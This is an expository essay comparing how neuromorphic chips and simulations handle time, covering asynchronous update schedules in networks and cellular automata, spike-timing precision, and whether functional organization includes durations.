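SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester, consists of a very large number of small processors like those in mobile phones. The processors are clocked and run ordinary software. Each has a timer that interrupts it at regular intervals, typically every millisecond, and it then updates its neurons one after another. Spikes travel between processors as small packets, which can arrive at any time. The receiving processor stores them until they are due. SpiNNaker2 has faster processors and special hardware for neural networks, but works in the same general way. Tang and colleagues classify both as asynchronous only between cores.

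Unlike Loihi's cores, SpiNNaker's processors do not wait for each other when one falls behind. Their timers may also be slightly out of phase, so a packet sent near the end of one processor's step may count towards either of two steps at its destination, depending on how long it takes to arrive. Small differences in physical delay can therefore change what the network does. Loihi's barrier prevents this by making every core wait until the spikes have arrived. SpiNNaker's behaviour thus depends partly on physical durations in a way that Loihi's does not, even though SpiNNaker is built from ordinary clocked processors.

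### Speck: no time step, and usually no leak

*Speck* (Richter, Xing and colleagues, 2023) describes a digital chip of the same name that processes each spike as it arrives. The chip combines a camera of 128 by 128 pixels with nine processing cores, one for each layer of a network. A pixel sends its address when the light falling on it changes by a set proportion. The first core adds the appropriate weight to each neuron that the pixel affects, and any neuron that passes its threshold sends a spike to the next core. The cores use four-phase handshakes and dual-rail encoding, and never wait for a shared time step. An event takes 3.36 microseconds to pass through all nine layers. The cores are idle when nothing changes in front of the camera.

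The arbiter takes 2.5 to 7.5 nanoseconds to read one pixel. If a flash set off all 16,384 pixels, reading them would take about 41 to 123 microseconds. Richter and colleagues accept this delay because natural scenes rarely require faster readout.

A leak is awkward in an event-driven chip because a leaking neuron's state has to fall even when no spike arrives. In Speck, an external tick makes the core go through its active neurons and adjust each one. Paredes-Vallés, Miyatani and Scheper (2025), in *Realizing Fully-Integrated, Low-Power, Event-Based Pupil Tracking with Neuromorphic Hardware*, point out that the tick conflicts with the rest of the design and that most users leave the leak out. Without a leak, a neuron's state depends only on the order of the spikes it receives, so two spikes have the same combined effect whether they arrive 2 milliseconds or an hour apart.

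Speck is therefore the digital design closest to the idea of an event-driven chip, but its neurons lack the leaky neuron's sensitivity to time. A designer could restore that sensitivity without a regular tick by having each neuron calculate its decay when the next spike arrives. But the calculation would require the elapsed time, which something on the chip would have to measure.

Paredes-Vallés and colleagues moved the timing back outside the network in a wearable eye tracker that has a Speck2f, a commercial version of the chip, for each eye. The spiking network has no fixed time step, but an ordinary microcontroller reads 15 output neurons and estimates the pupil's position every 10 milliseconds, combining the neurons' recent activity with a stored average.

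### Analog neurons

In the DYNAP-SE chip, from the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, each neuron has its own analog circuit, which behaves much like a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and runs at a speed similar to a real neuron's. In *Inertial Asynchronous Computation*, Gökmen, Fruchart and colleagues (2026) used the chip for a memory that recalls sequences of patterns, described in the next section. They note that its circuits emulate neurons and synapses in continuous time. Each neuron's voltage changes continuously, so no signal is needed to time its updates.

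The disadvantage is that small differences in manufacturing make neuron circuits with the same settings respond differently, and temperature changes their behaviour too.

Even these neurons communicate digitally. When a neuron's voltage crosses its threshold, the chip encodes the spike as an address and uses arbiters and handshakes to send it. Su and colleagues report that the arbiters and routing memory account for more than 80 percent of this design's power. A spike can leave a neuron at any moment, but it may have to queue before reaching the next neuron.

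BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, also has analog neurons, but they run about a thousand times faster than biological ones. A process that takes 10 milliseconds in a brain takes about 10 microseconds on the chip. The chip's speed depends on the sizes of its capacitors and currents, so a user cannot slow it to the pace of a brain as one might slow a program. Clocked digital circuits around the neurons handle the spikes and adjust the synapses.

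### How the designs compare

A chip has real-time coupling only when someone connects it to suitable surroundings, so the last column shows whether its speed makes this possible.

| Design | What advances a neuron's state | Works without a global clock | Continuous change of state | Duration dependence | Real-time coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | A shared tick, usually every 1 ms | No | No | Only on the number of ticks | Yes, at a suitable tick rate |
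| Loihi, Loihi 2 | A barrier, once all cores have finished | Yes, but all cores share each step | No | Only on the number of steps | If every step finishes in time |
| SpiNNaker, SpiNNaker2 | A timer in each core | Yes | No | Yes, near step boundaries | Yes |
| Speck without leak | An incoming spike | Yes | No | No, only on order | Yes |
| DYNAP-SE | Currents in an analog circuit | Yes | Yes, apart from spikes | Yes | Yes |
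| BrainScaleS-2 | Currents in an analog circuit | Only in its analog neurons | Yes, apart from spikes | Yes | Only with very fast surroundings |

Only DYNAP-SE fully fits the common description of neuromorphic chips as computing asynchronously in continuous time. BrainScaleS-2 fits if the description applies to its neurons and not to the digital circuits around them. Speck and the clockless chip of Oliveira Gomes and Rontani, whose neurons count spikes in whole numbers, fit if "continuous time" means only that events can happen at any moment. TrueNorth and Loihi, which are among the best-known neuromorphic chips, do not fit because their neurons update in discrete time steps.

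### Event-driven computation and event-driven execution

Muzy (2026), in *From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins*, distinguishes two meanings of "event-driven". In event-driven computation, the model's neurons respond to spikes. In event-driven execution, events rather than a global clock also govern how the hardware communicates, schedules its work and coordinates its parts. Muzy is interested in computer models that exchange signals with a living brain. The hardware's scheduling matters for such a model because it has to respond in the right order and within a limited time.

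Muzy places Loihi, TrueNorth and BrainChip's commercial chip Akida in the first group. Their neurons respond to events, but the hardware still relies partly on clocked control, time-multiplexing or fixed schedules. Muzy places SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS in the second.

The distinction is useful, but the chips' assignment to groups is doubtful. SpiNNaker's processors also time-multiplex their neurons, and a timer triggers the updates. Loihi's barrier responds to events, since each step begins when the cores signal that they have finished. The real difference between the two chips is that Loihi's cores wait for each other and SpiNNaker's do not. TrueNorth only partly fits the first group, because it applies a leak to every neuron at every tick, whether or not a spike has arrived.

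Speck, which Muzy does not discuss, is more clearly event-driven than SpiNNaker because its cores process spikes immediately and without global coordination. However, without the leak, its neurons respond the same way whether the interval between spikes is short or long. Event-driven execution determines when the hardware computes, but it doesn't guarantee that the time between events affects the result.

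## When the order of updates changes what a network does

Two units, A and B, are each either 0 or 1, and each copies the other whenever it updates. A starts at 1 and B at 0, written (1,0). If they update together, they swap values at every step, alternating between (0,1) and (1,0) forever. If A updates first, it copies B's 0 and the pair stays at (0,0). If B updates first, it copies A's 1 and the pair stays at (1,1). The three cases have the same wiring, rule and starting state, and differ only in their schedule, the order in which the units update.

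The alternation eventually ends even if the two units almost always update together. If each unit independently has a 99 percent chance of updating at each step, there is about a 2 percent chance per step that only one of them does, and the pair then settles permanently. On average this takes about 50 steps.

The states (0,0) and (1,1) last under any schedule because copying no longer changes anything. More generally, a network in any state stays there under every schedule if no unit's rule would change that unit's value. Activity that consists of continual change may not last under a different schedule. Noual and Sené (2017) study this "sensitivity to synchronism" in networks of two-valued units and relate it to the networks' structure.

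A network's update schedule is separate from its hardware's clock. Loihi has no global clock, but its barrier imposes a synchronous schedule by keeping all the neurons on the same time step. An ordinary clocked computer can run either synchronous or asynchronous schedules.

### Recalling a pattern and replaying a sequence

A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory with N neurons, each either +1 or −1. Gökmen and colleagues write its update rule as

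xᵢ(t + Δt) = sign( Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t) + ηᵢ(t) )  (1)

Here xᵢ is the state of neuron i, Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection to it from neuron j, and ηᵢ is random noise. The neuron becomes +1 if its total input is positive and −1 if it is negative. To store a set of patterns, let ξᵢᵏ be the value of neuron i in pattern k, and set

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ ξᵢᵏ · ξⱼᵏ

Suppose the network starts in a damaged version of pattern 1. Let m be its overlap with the original, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no resemblance. The input to neuron i is roughly m · ξᵢ¹, which has the same sign as the neuron's value in pattern 1. Whichever neuron updates next will move to its correct value or stay there. Each correction raises m, which strengthens the input to the other neurons, so the network recalls the pattern under either schedule.

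This requires a starting state that resembles a stored pattern. The two copying units form a small Hopfield network, with 0 in place of −1, that stores the pattern (1,1) and its opposite, (0,0). The state (1,0) is equally close to both, so the outcome depends on the update schedule.

To replay patterns in order, the network needs asymmetric connections that push each pattern towards the next:

Kᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ ξᵢᵏ⁺¹ · ξⱼᵏ

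With K in place of J in equation 1, a synchronous network in pattern 1 jumps to pattern 2, then to pattern 3, and so on. An asynchronous network departs from this sequence during the first sweep, the period in which every neuron updates once. When a fraction s of the neurons has moved to pattern 2, the input to the others pushes them towards pattern 2 with a strength of about 1 − s and towards pattern 3 with a strength of about s. Once s exceeds one half, the push towards pattern 3 is stronger, so the remaining neurons skip pattern 2. The next sweep therefore starts with about half the neurons in pattern 2 and half in pattern 3.

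Gökmen and colleagues report that the asynchronous network gets stuck in mixtures of patterns. The synchronous network can replay a sequence of up to about 0.269 patterns per neuron. For the asynchronous network this limit is zero, because the length of sequence it can replay does not grow in proportion to its size.

Their solution is to add a second population of neurons, p, with one partner for each neuron in the first:

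xᵢ(t + Δt) = sign( Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t) + λ · pᵢ(t) + ηᵢˣ(t) )  (2a)

pᵢ(t + Δt) = sign( Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t) + ηᵢᵖ(t) )  (2b)

The x neurons hold the current pattern because J is symmetric. The p neurons receive that pattern as input and take on the next one in the sequence. Each p neuron then pushes its partner x neuron towards the next pattern with strength λ. A change in one x neuron can now push other x neurons along the sequence only through the p neurons, which takes time.

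Gökmen and colleagues call this effect inertia, by analogy with a moving ball. The x neurons correspond to the ball's position and the p neurons to its momentum, which carries it over bumps where it would otherwise stop. The network still passes through mixtures, but whenever one population is in a mixture, the other holds a single pattern and can correct it. At large λ, the sequence advances by two patterns every three sweeps.

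If λ is too small, the network recalls one pattern and never moves on to the next. It can replay sequences only up to a limit of about 0.17 stored patterns per neuron, beyond which recall abruptly fails and the network retrieves nothing. That figure counts the neurons in only one of the two populations. Counting both, the limit is about 0.085, less than a third of the synchronous network's limit with a single population.

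The simulations also had a fairly orderly schedule, in which each neuron updated exactly once per sweep, in random order. Replay failed when neurons were picked entirely at random, so that some updated several times before others updated at all. It worked again when each neuron had a refractory period, as real neurons do, which prevented it from updating again for a short time after each update.

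The researchers then built the network on DYNAP-SE, a chip whose analog neurons run without a clock, using 256 spiking neurons for each population. They stored four patterns shaped like the digits 1 to 4 and stimulated the chip with a 4 for half a second. The network then cycled through the digits in order, holding each for about 200 milliseconds. When they stored more patterns, it failed at roughly 44, about the same load as the simulated network. The agreement is encouraging, though they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously derived the two-valued model from the chip's continuous dynamics.

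The chip's refractory period was 7.7 milliseconds. Replay worked only if the refractory period was long enough relative to the time constant of the slow synapses. Otherwise, the digits blurred together. The network can therefore run without a clock, but it depends on relative timing.

### Patterns that need simultaneous updates

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same rule, based on their own state and their neighbours' states. Traditionally, all the cells update at once. In 1984 Ingerson and Buvel asked how much of the interesting behaviour came from the rules and how much from updating every cell simultaneously. Fatès and Morvan (2005), in *An Experimental Study of Robustness to Asynchronism for Elementary Cellular Automata*, recount that changing the update schedule significantly altered some automata and left others unaffected.

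The best-known cellular automaton is Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. A row of three live cells, called a blinker, flips between horizontal and vertical when all the cells update together. If the cells update one at a time and an end cell is updated first, that cell dies, the other two no longer have enough live neighbours, and the pattern disappears. A two-by-two block of live cells survives any schedule because the rule never changes it.

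In *Nonsynchronous updating in the multiverse of cellular automata* (2015), the familiar patterns of the Game of Life disappear when randomly chosen cells update one at a time on a grid of 100 by 50 cells. A labyrinth takes their place, with about 44 percent of the cells alive. Early experiments suggested that these labyrinths freeze, but they used grids no larger than 20 by 20. According to Fatès (2014), in *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata*, later work traced the freezing to the small grids. It found that the Game of Life instead settles down when updates are nearly synchronous, and forms labyrinths that keep changing when synchrony falls below a critical level.

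Fatès and Morvan tested the 256 elementary rules, in which the cells form a line, have two states and respond only to their immediate neighbours. They used a ring of 50 cells and varied the chance that each cell updated at each step from 20 to 100 percent. After 5,000 steps, they measured the proportion of cells in state 1. For some rules, this proportion changed gradually as synchrony fell. For others, including rule 110, it changed abruptly as soon as the updates were not perfectly synchronous. Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting pattern. The test can miss changes, since a pattern may break up without altering the proportion of 1s.

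Many of the rules that do not depend on the schedule are commutative, meaning that when two cells are both due to change, updating them in either order, or together, always gives the same result. Baburin, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata*, explain that every cell under such a rule goes through the same series of values whatever the schedule, though not at the same times. The two copying units fail this condition because both are due to change at (1,0), but once A has copied B, B is no longer due to change.

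Rule 212 passes. It makes a cell copy its left neighbour only when the cell matches its right neighbour. Two adjacent cells can never both be due to change, because the left cell changes only if the two match and the right cell changes only if they differ.

Gökmen and colleagues found that 18 of the 256 elementary rules are commutative, and all 18 behave simply. Rule 110 is not among them. When they ran it asynchronously, about 35 percent of the cells had the wrong value in one test and about 50 percent in another. Cells responded to combinations of old and new values that never occur when all the cells update together.

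The update schedule can also change the conclusions scientists draw from a model. Nowak and May had simulated players on a grid who either cooperate or defect and copy their most successful neighbour. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in shifting patterns. In 1993 Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated one of these simulations on a 99 by 99 grid, starting with a single defector. Synchronous updates produced the same patterns, but when players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. Asynchrony does not always destroy cooperation, however, because cooperation lasted in later simulations that used continuous time, over a wide range of conditions.

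Huberman and Glance also had players respond to out-of-date scores, and found that more cooperation survived with longer delays. Gökmen and colleagues' second population makes neurons respond to a slightly earlier state. In both cases, some memory of earlier states restored behaviour that asynchrony had removed.

Updating one unit at a time is not necessarily a realistic model of nature, because it captures the order of events but not their duration. In many biological systems, changes of state take time, and changes in different cells can overlap. The usual argument for one-at-a-time updating is that events in continuous time almost never coincide exactly, so only their order matters. Fatès points out that this assumes changes of state take practically no time.

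### How an asynchronous network can emulate a synchronous one

Rule 110 fails without synchrony, but a different asynchronous network can reproduce its behaviour exactly. *Asynchronous Automata Networks Can Emulate Any Synchronous Automata Network* (Nehaniv, 2003) proves that this is possible for any synchronous network in which each node has finitely many neighbours. Nakamura and Toffoli had found versions of this result for cellular automata in the 1970s, but without complete proofs.

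Each node in the new network stores its current state, its previous state and a counter that runs 0, 1, 2 and back to 0. Nodes can update in any order, provided that none stops updating forever. When a node's turn comes, it follows these rules:

1. If any neighbour's counter is one behind, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, if the node's own counter is 1 or 2, advance the counter.
3. Otherwise, apply the original network's rule, save the old state as the previous state, and set the counter to 1. For any neighbour whose counter is already at 1, use its previous state instead of its current one.

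The copying units again start at (1,0), with both counters at 0. If A goes first, it saves its own 1, copies B's 0 and sets its counter to 1. If A's turn comes again before B's, A does nothing, because B's counter is behind. When B's turn comes, A's counter is ahead, so B copies the 1 that A saved. The pair is now at (0,1), just as if both had updated together.

Neighbours' counters never differ by more than one advance, so three values are enough to show whether a neighbour is behind, level or ahead. The network cannot deadlock, because a node waits only for neighbours that have advanced less, and the node that has advanced least can always proceed.

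Nodes separated by more links can be further out of step. If the shortest path between two nodes has d links, they can differ by up to (d + 2)/3 steps of the original network, rounded down, so nodes ten links apart can differ by four steps. The network as a whole may never be in one of the original network's states at any moment. To reconstruct one, an observer has to collect the nodes' values from different moments.

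For the emulation, a node that originally had n states needs 3n², so a two-state node needs 12 and a ten-state node needs 300. Baburin and colleagues reduce this to 4n for common kinds of grid and 3n for a line of cells. But their method uses four cells for each original cell on a flat grid and two on a line, so it doesn't reduce the total memory.

It also takes longer, because nodes waste turns waiting. Hayes, Janes and Moore, in *Life Won't Wait!*, calculate an upper limit on the slowdown S when nodes update at random times and none has more than D neighbours:

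S · exp(1 − S) ≥ 1/(1 + D)

In the Game of Life, where each node has 8 neighbours (D = 8), a node needs at most about 4.8 turns on average for each successful advance. With 10,000 neighbours, the limit is only about 12.8. In Nehaniv's version, one advance in three applies the original rule, so these figures would be three times as high.

Finally, the new network needs two-way connections even where the original had one-way ones. A node has to detect that its neighbours have caught up before it moves on, much as a sender in an asynchronous circuit needs an acknowledgement. Baburin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this requirement in general. Some lines of cells in which information travels in only one direction can carry out any computation when they update synchronously. But if such lines have to work under every possible asynchronous schedule, they can do no more than a machine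 with a fixed, finite memory. Nobody knows how much they can do if the updates are random.

The extra states are sometimes unavoidable too. *On simulation in automata networks* (2020) shows that, when nodes have three or more states, some synchronous networks cannot be reproduced by a network that updates one node at a time and has the same number of nodes and states.

Gökmen and colleagues used a similar counter to run rule 110 on their two-population network. The second population already stored the extra state each cell needed, but it could not control when a cell advanced. After they added a three-valued local clock to each cell, the network reproduced rule 110 without error under asynchronous updates.

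### How a synchronous machine can emulate an asynchronous network

Simulating asynchronous updates on a clocked computer is easier, because the computer can repeatedly choose one node at random and update only that node. Huberman and Glance did this, and so did the researchers who ran the Game of Life and rule 110 asynchronously.

A machine that updates all its cells together can also make the updating partly asynchronous, as *Perturbing the topology of the Game of Life increases its robustness* describes, if each cell applies its rule with some probability and otherwise keeps its state. Fatès says that choosing nodes one by one at random is nearly equivalent to giving each node its own randomly ticking clock in continuous time, apart from a change of time scale. If nothing changes between updates, a computer that follows the same order of events goes through the same series of states.

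Each kind of network can emulate the other, so the lack of a global clock does not by itself make new computations possible. Anyone who thinks brains can do something clocked machines cannot has to point to another property.

Despite the equivalence, the same wiring can compute different things under the two schedules. Nehaniv's network reproduces the original's behaviour by adding memory, counters and return connections. The synchronous schedule is also sometimes the less powerful one. *On Symmetry versus Asynchronism* (2021) describes a family of networks with symmetric connections that can emulate any other network if their nodes update in up to three groups, one after another, but not if all the nodes update together. A simulation that copied every connection in a brain correctly but updated all the neurons at once might therefore behave quite differently from the brain.

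Nehaniv's proof also assumes that nodes change state instantly and that their neighbours can read the new state at once. Nehaniv lists networks with gradual changes and delayed signals as an open problem. Real neurons have both, so a machine that emulates them has to reproduce what happens between spikes as well as the order of the spikes.

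## How closely a clocked machine can reproduce continuous timing

To behave like the original, a simulated nervous system must reproduce spike timing wherever that timing affects what the network does. Whether a clocked machine can do this depends on how precisely nervous systems time their spikes and on how the program represents time.

### The precision of real neurons

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested how consistently a single neuron times its spikes. Working with slices of rat cortex, they used drugs to suppress input from other cells and injected the same current into a neuron about 25 times. When the current was steady for 0.9 seconds, the timing of the first spike had a standard deviation of 0.62 milliseconds across trials. For the last spike, the standard deviation was 31 milliseconds, because small variations in the intervals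 between spikes added up.

They then used a current that fluctuated randomly, like the combined input from many synapses, and repeated exactly the same fluctuations on every trial. This time the spikes stayed precise throughout. In the best recordings from each of ten cells, nearly all the spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation of less than 1 millisecond.

Fluctuations help because they carry the voltage through the threshold steeply. If noise shifts the voltage by a small amount ΔV, the time of the crossing shifts by about

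Δt ≈ ΔV / (dV/dt)

A shift of half a millivolt moves the spike by 0.5 milliseconds if the voltage is rising at 1 millivolt per millisecond, but by 5 milliseconds if it is rising a tenth as fast.

Mainen and Sejnowski caution that they bypassed the synapses, which may be less reliable, and that precise spikes do not prove that the brain uses their timing. Hearing provides better evidence that the brain uses spike timing. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, and the brain uses the delay to work out the direction. Carr and MacLeod (2010), in *Microseconds Matter*, put the useful range of delays for humans at about 600 microseconds. Brainstem neurons detect the delay by responding when signals from the two ears arrive at the same time.

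In *Identification of the Smallest Perceivable Interaural Time Differences*, Thavam (2018) measured the shortest delay between the ears that people can detect. With half-second bursts of low-frequency noise, the average was 7.0 microseconds for nine trained listeners and 17.7 microseconds for 52 untrained listeners. A neuron's spike can last more than a hundred times as long as the 7-microsecond delay.

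Single nerve fibres are much less precise than the listener. *Time Is of the Essence*, a 2022 review of how neurons use timing, reports that their spike times vary randomly by about 100 to 200 microseconds. But the brain can combine many spikes. Averaging n independent measurements divides their random error by √n, so 400 measurements, each off by about 200 microseconds, give an average off by about 10.

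People can detect a difference of about 10 microseconds between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. A processor with a 1 GHz clock completes 10,000 cycles in that time. If a spike arrives just as a flip-flop reads its input, the processor may register it one cycle late, an error of one nanosecond. The clock is therefore easily precise enough to match human hearing. Simulations lose far more precision through their time steps than through the processor's clock.

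### What a 1-millisecond step does to a neuron

The two leaky neurons from the first section fire after 10.99 and 10.36 milliseconds. If they start together and return to rest after each spike, they drift apart by about 0.63 milliseconds each time, and after eight spikes they are nearly half a cycle out of step.

A simulation with a 1-millisecond time step detects both crossings at 11 milliseconds and resets both neurons at that time. This repeats, so the neurons fire together every 11 milliseconds for as long as the program runs. Over 1,000 milliseconds, the second neuron fires 90 times instead of 96.

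The simulation makes these mistakes even if it computes the voltage perfectly between spikes. Measure voltage from rest, in units of the threshold, and let D be the level that the current would eventually produce if the neuron never fired. For a time step h, the exact update is

u(t + h) = D + (u(t) − D) · exp(−h/τ)

For the second neuron, D is 1.55, and the voltage is 0.980 after 10 milliseconds and 1.034 after 11. Both values are correct, but the program records the spike and resets the voltage to zero at 11 milliseconds, which is 0.64 milliseconds too late. The neuron should have been recharging during that time. Shelley and Tao (2001) show in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks* that this late reset limits a simulation's accuracy however well it calculates everything else.

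The remedy is to estimate when the voltage crossed the threshold. A straight line between the two values gives

10 + (1 − 0.980) / (1.034 − 0.980) ≈ 10.37 milliseconds

which is wrong by only about 0.01 milliseconds. The program then restarts the neuron from rest at 10.37, so that by 11 milliseconds it has recharged to 9 percent of the threshold. With this correction, the simulated neuron fires 96 times in a second, as it should, even though the time step is still 1 millisecond.

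### Synchrony created by the time grid

Rounding made the two neurons fire together when they should have drifted out of sync. Similar errors can spread through a network. In *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998) found that standard methods needed very small time steps to reproduce synchrony correctly. They proposed estimating when spikes occur between steps.

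Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007), in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, extended this test with 128 neurons that all excited each other. They measured synchrony as

S = (variance over time of the average voltage) / (average variance over time of each neuron's voltage)

S is 1 if all the voltages rise and fall together, and close to 0 in a large network whose neurons are out of step. When the program rounded spikes to the grid, S was considerably wrong even with a time step of about 0.03 milliseconds, but when it estimated the spike times between grid points, S was accurate with a step of 0.25 milliseconds. The spike times had to be accurate to about 10 microseconds to keep the error in synchrony to around 1 percent.

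### Computing spikes between steps

Morrison and colleagues' program advances the whole network in equal time steps but gives each spike an offset recording when it occurred within its step. In one version, this time-driven network contains event-driven neurons, which sort their incoming spikes by offset and compute their voltage exactly from one spike to the next. Every signal takes at least one step to reach its target, so all the spikes due in a step were sent in earlier steps and are available to sort.

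Estimating spike times also makes shortening the time step more effective. Making the step one tenth as long reduces the timing error tenfold if the program rounds spikes to the grid, a hundredfold if it estimates their times with a straight line, and ten-thousandfold if it uses a cubic curve. The error stops shrinking at about 10⁻¹⁴ milliseconds, close to the limit of the computer's standard number format.

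Shelley and Tao simulated a ring of 128 neurons for one second of model time and compared the step sizes that different methods needed for six-digit accuracy. The simplest kind of method needed steps of 1 nanosecond, a better one with linear estimates needed 10 microseconds, and their own, with cubic estimates, needed 500 microseconds. The simplest method therefore takes half a million times as many steps as theirs.

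A fully event-driven simulator calculates when each neuron will next fire or receive a spike and jumps to the earliest of these events, instead of advancing in time steps. For a leaky neuron with a steady current, the firing time has an exact formula, τ · ln(D / (D − 1)). Many other models have no such formula, so the simulator has to approximate their firing times. Morrison and colleagues argue that accuracy depends mainly on the neuron's equations, and they reject the common belief that event-driven simulations are exact and time-driven ones approximate.

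Event-driven simulation also saves little work when events are frequent. A cortical neuron with 10,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average. However, a time-stepped program that checks the voltage only at the end of each step can miss a spike, because the voltage may rise above the threshold and fall back within the step.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two almost identical starting states lead to completely different behaviour. Morrison and colleagues also simulated a chaotic network of 12,800 neurons and 15.6 million synapses. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, which is enough to produce a different pattern of spikes soon afterwards. Smaller time steps delay the divergence but cannot prevent it.

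Campero and colleagues summarize Landgrebe and Smith's argument that computers cannot be conscious because consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and environment. Engineers design digital computers to suppress chaos, and a computer can only approximate the equations that describe a chaotic system.

A clocked circuit removes small variations in voltage, but this doesn't stop the program it runs from being chaotic. Morrison and colleagues' network was chaotic while running on ordinary digital computers.

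A clocked simulation only approximates a continuous trajectory, but a brain could not repeat its own exact trajectory either. Suppose, for illustration, that timing errors in a network grow tenfold every 10 milliseconds. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁴ milliseconds would then take 140 milliseconds to reach one millisecond. Eliasmith cites measurements in which the arrival times of spikes sent along a 10-centimetre nerve fibre varied by a few microseconds. At the same growth rate, a 5-microsecond variation would reach one millisecond in 23 milliseconds. Two runs of the same brain from the same state would therefore diverge sooner than a good simulation would diverge from the exact solution of its equations. Even Mainen and Sejnowski's isolated neurons occasionally dropped a spike or shifted one by tens of milliseconds when the input was identical.

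A brain cannot count on following one exact trajectory, so a simulation should reproduce the range of things the brain might do and how likely each is. It can include random noise for this purpose, but it may still get the range or the likelihoods wrong, as the errors in synchrony show. Shelley and Tao noted in 2001 that it was still an open question whether computed trajectories of neural networks stay close to any true trajectory of the same equations. When a large-scale effect might be an artefact of the time grid, Morrison and colleagues suggest running the simulation again with spike times computed between steps.

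### Equations that no program can solve

Campero and colleagues also discuss a result by the mathematicians Pour-El and Richards, who showed that some differential equations have solutions no digital computer can compute. Computing a number here means being able to produce as many correct digits as anyone asks for. If brains followed such equations, a computer might be unable to reproduce what they do. Campero and colleagues leave open whether brains do anything a digital computer can't, and whether consciousness would require it.

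The result concerns certain equations, so anyone who applies it to brains needs a reason to think the brain's equations are among them. The leaky neuron's exact update formula shows that its equations are not.

Noise weakens the objection further. If only the first few digits of a voltage affect what a neuron does, the uncomputable remainder makes no difference. A rule that covers infinitely many inputs could still be uncomputable even if each answer needed only a few digits, but a noisy brain with a limited lifespan can distinguish only finitely many input histories. A table could in principle list the probability of each response to each history, to any chosen precision, although it would be far too large to build. This removes the objection in principle but does not show that an efficient program exists.

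Eliasmith makes a similar reply to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who thought digital machines might be severely limited because they cannot represent every real number. Eliasmith answers that neurons, too, can only approximate functions of real numbers.

### Whether noise makes the brain discrete

Eliasmith's case that the brain is discrete at about 1 millisecond, at the level that explains cognition, rests on how much information a spike can carry. If a neuron fires r times per second and a receiver can time its spikes to within Δt, the upper limit is roughly

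log₂(e / (r · Δt)) bits per spike

where e is about 2.718. At 10 spikes per second and a precision of 10 microseconds, this is 14.7 bits, and each halving of Δt adds one more. With the 0.4-millisecond precision at which coding efficiency peaks, Eliasmith puts the actual figure at about 3 bits. He infers that another device able to transmit information at a similar rate could process information as the brain does.

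The argument assumes that all information passes through spikes before it affects cognition. Some scientists reject this. Campero and colleagues describe theories in which the brain's electric fields also carry information, partly because neurons can use them to influence their neighbours directly. Eliasmith argues that hormones and other widespread influences may change how neurons signal but cannot remove the noise. The same is probably true of electric fields, but we could not use a limit calculated from spikes to determine how precise the fields are.

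Hearing is a harder case because people can detect delays of about 10 microseconds between sounds reaching their two ears, while a machine with 1-millisecond steps would put two spikes that far apart in the same step 99 times out of 100. Noise limits how precisely one spike can convey timing, but a group of neurons can convey finer timing than any of its members.

Independent noise in each neuron scatters spikes, whereas rounding spike times to a grid moves nearby spikes to the same moment. Morrison and colleagues found that rounding to the grid distorted synchrony more than their method did, even when the typical timing error of a single neuron was the same. A millisecond of noise in the brain therefore doesn't justify a 1-millisecond step in a simulation.

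Noise limits how precise neurons' signals can be, and a clocked machine can match that precision by using shorter steps or by computing spike times that fall between steps. Its stored voltages would still jump from one value to the next, so it would reproduce the timing without its state changing continuously.

### A network that uses timing in discrete ticks

Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) built the Continuous Thought Machine, an artificial network in which timing matters even though time advances in discrete "internal ticks". Each neuron has its own small network that processes its recent inputs, typically from the last 10 to 100 ticks, whereas in most artificial networks a neuron's output depends only on its present input.

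The machine bases its answers on how neurons' activity lines up over time. In the simplest version, the synchronization between neurons i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = Σₜ zᵢ(t) · zⱼ(t)

where zᵢ(t) is neuron i's output at tick t. If two neurons both produce the outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, their synchronization is 2. If one of them runs a tick later and produces 0, 1, 0, 1, it is 0. Each neuron is active equally often in both cases, so only the timing has changed. The full version also learns, for each pair of neurons, how quickly the influence of earlier ticks should fade.

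The machine correctly classified 72.47 percent of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using up to 50 ticks per image. Darlow and colleagues were not trying to set an accuracy record. Most images needed fewer than ten ticks to reach a certainty of 0.8, so the machine could stop early on easy ones.

On this task, only 3 of 8,196 pairs of neurons learned meaningful fading. Without fading, the sum is the same whatever order the ticks come in, so it reflects which neurons are active together but not when. Order still matters within each neuron, because each neuron processes its own history. In a maze task, which requires planning a route step by step, about 3 percent of the pairs learned to favour recent ticks.

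The ticks have no set duration. Shifting one neuron's timing by a tick relative to another's can change the machine's answer, but the answer would be the same whether each tick lasted a microsecond or an hour.

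## Whether functional organization includes timing

Functionalists think a system's functional organization determines its mental states, so they have to decide whether a fast and a slow run of a system like the Continuous Thought Machine have the same organization. The philosopher David Chalmers's definition of functional organization leaves out durations, but he added a condition that brings many of them back.

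### A definition with order but no durations

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle of organizational invariance: any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences. To specify an organization, he lists:

1. a number of components,
2. the possible states of each component,
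3. how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs, and how outputs depend on previous component states.

The word "previous" orders the states but does not specify the time between them. A component that becomes active if two others were active in the previous state can be a neuron that responds within 2 milliseconds or a clerk who checks two ledgers once a year.

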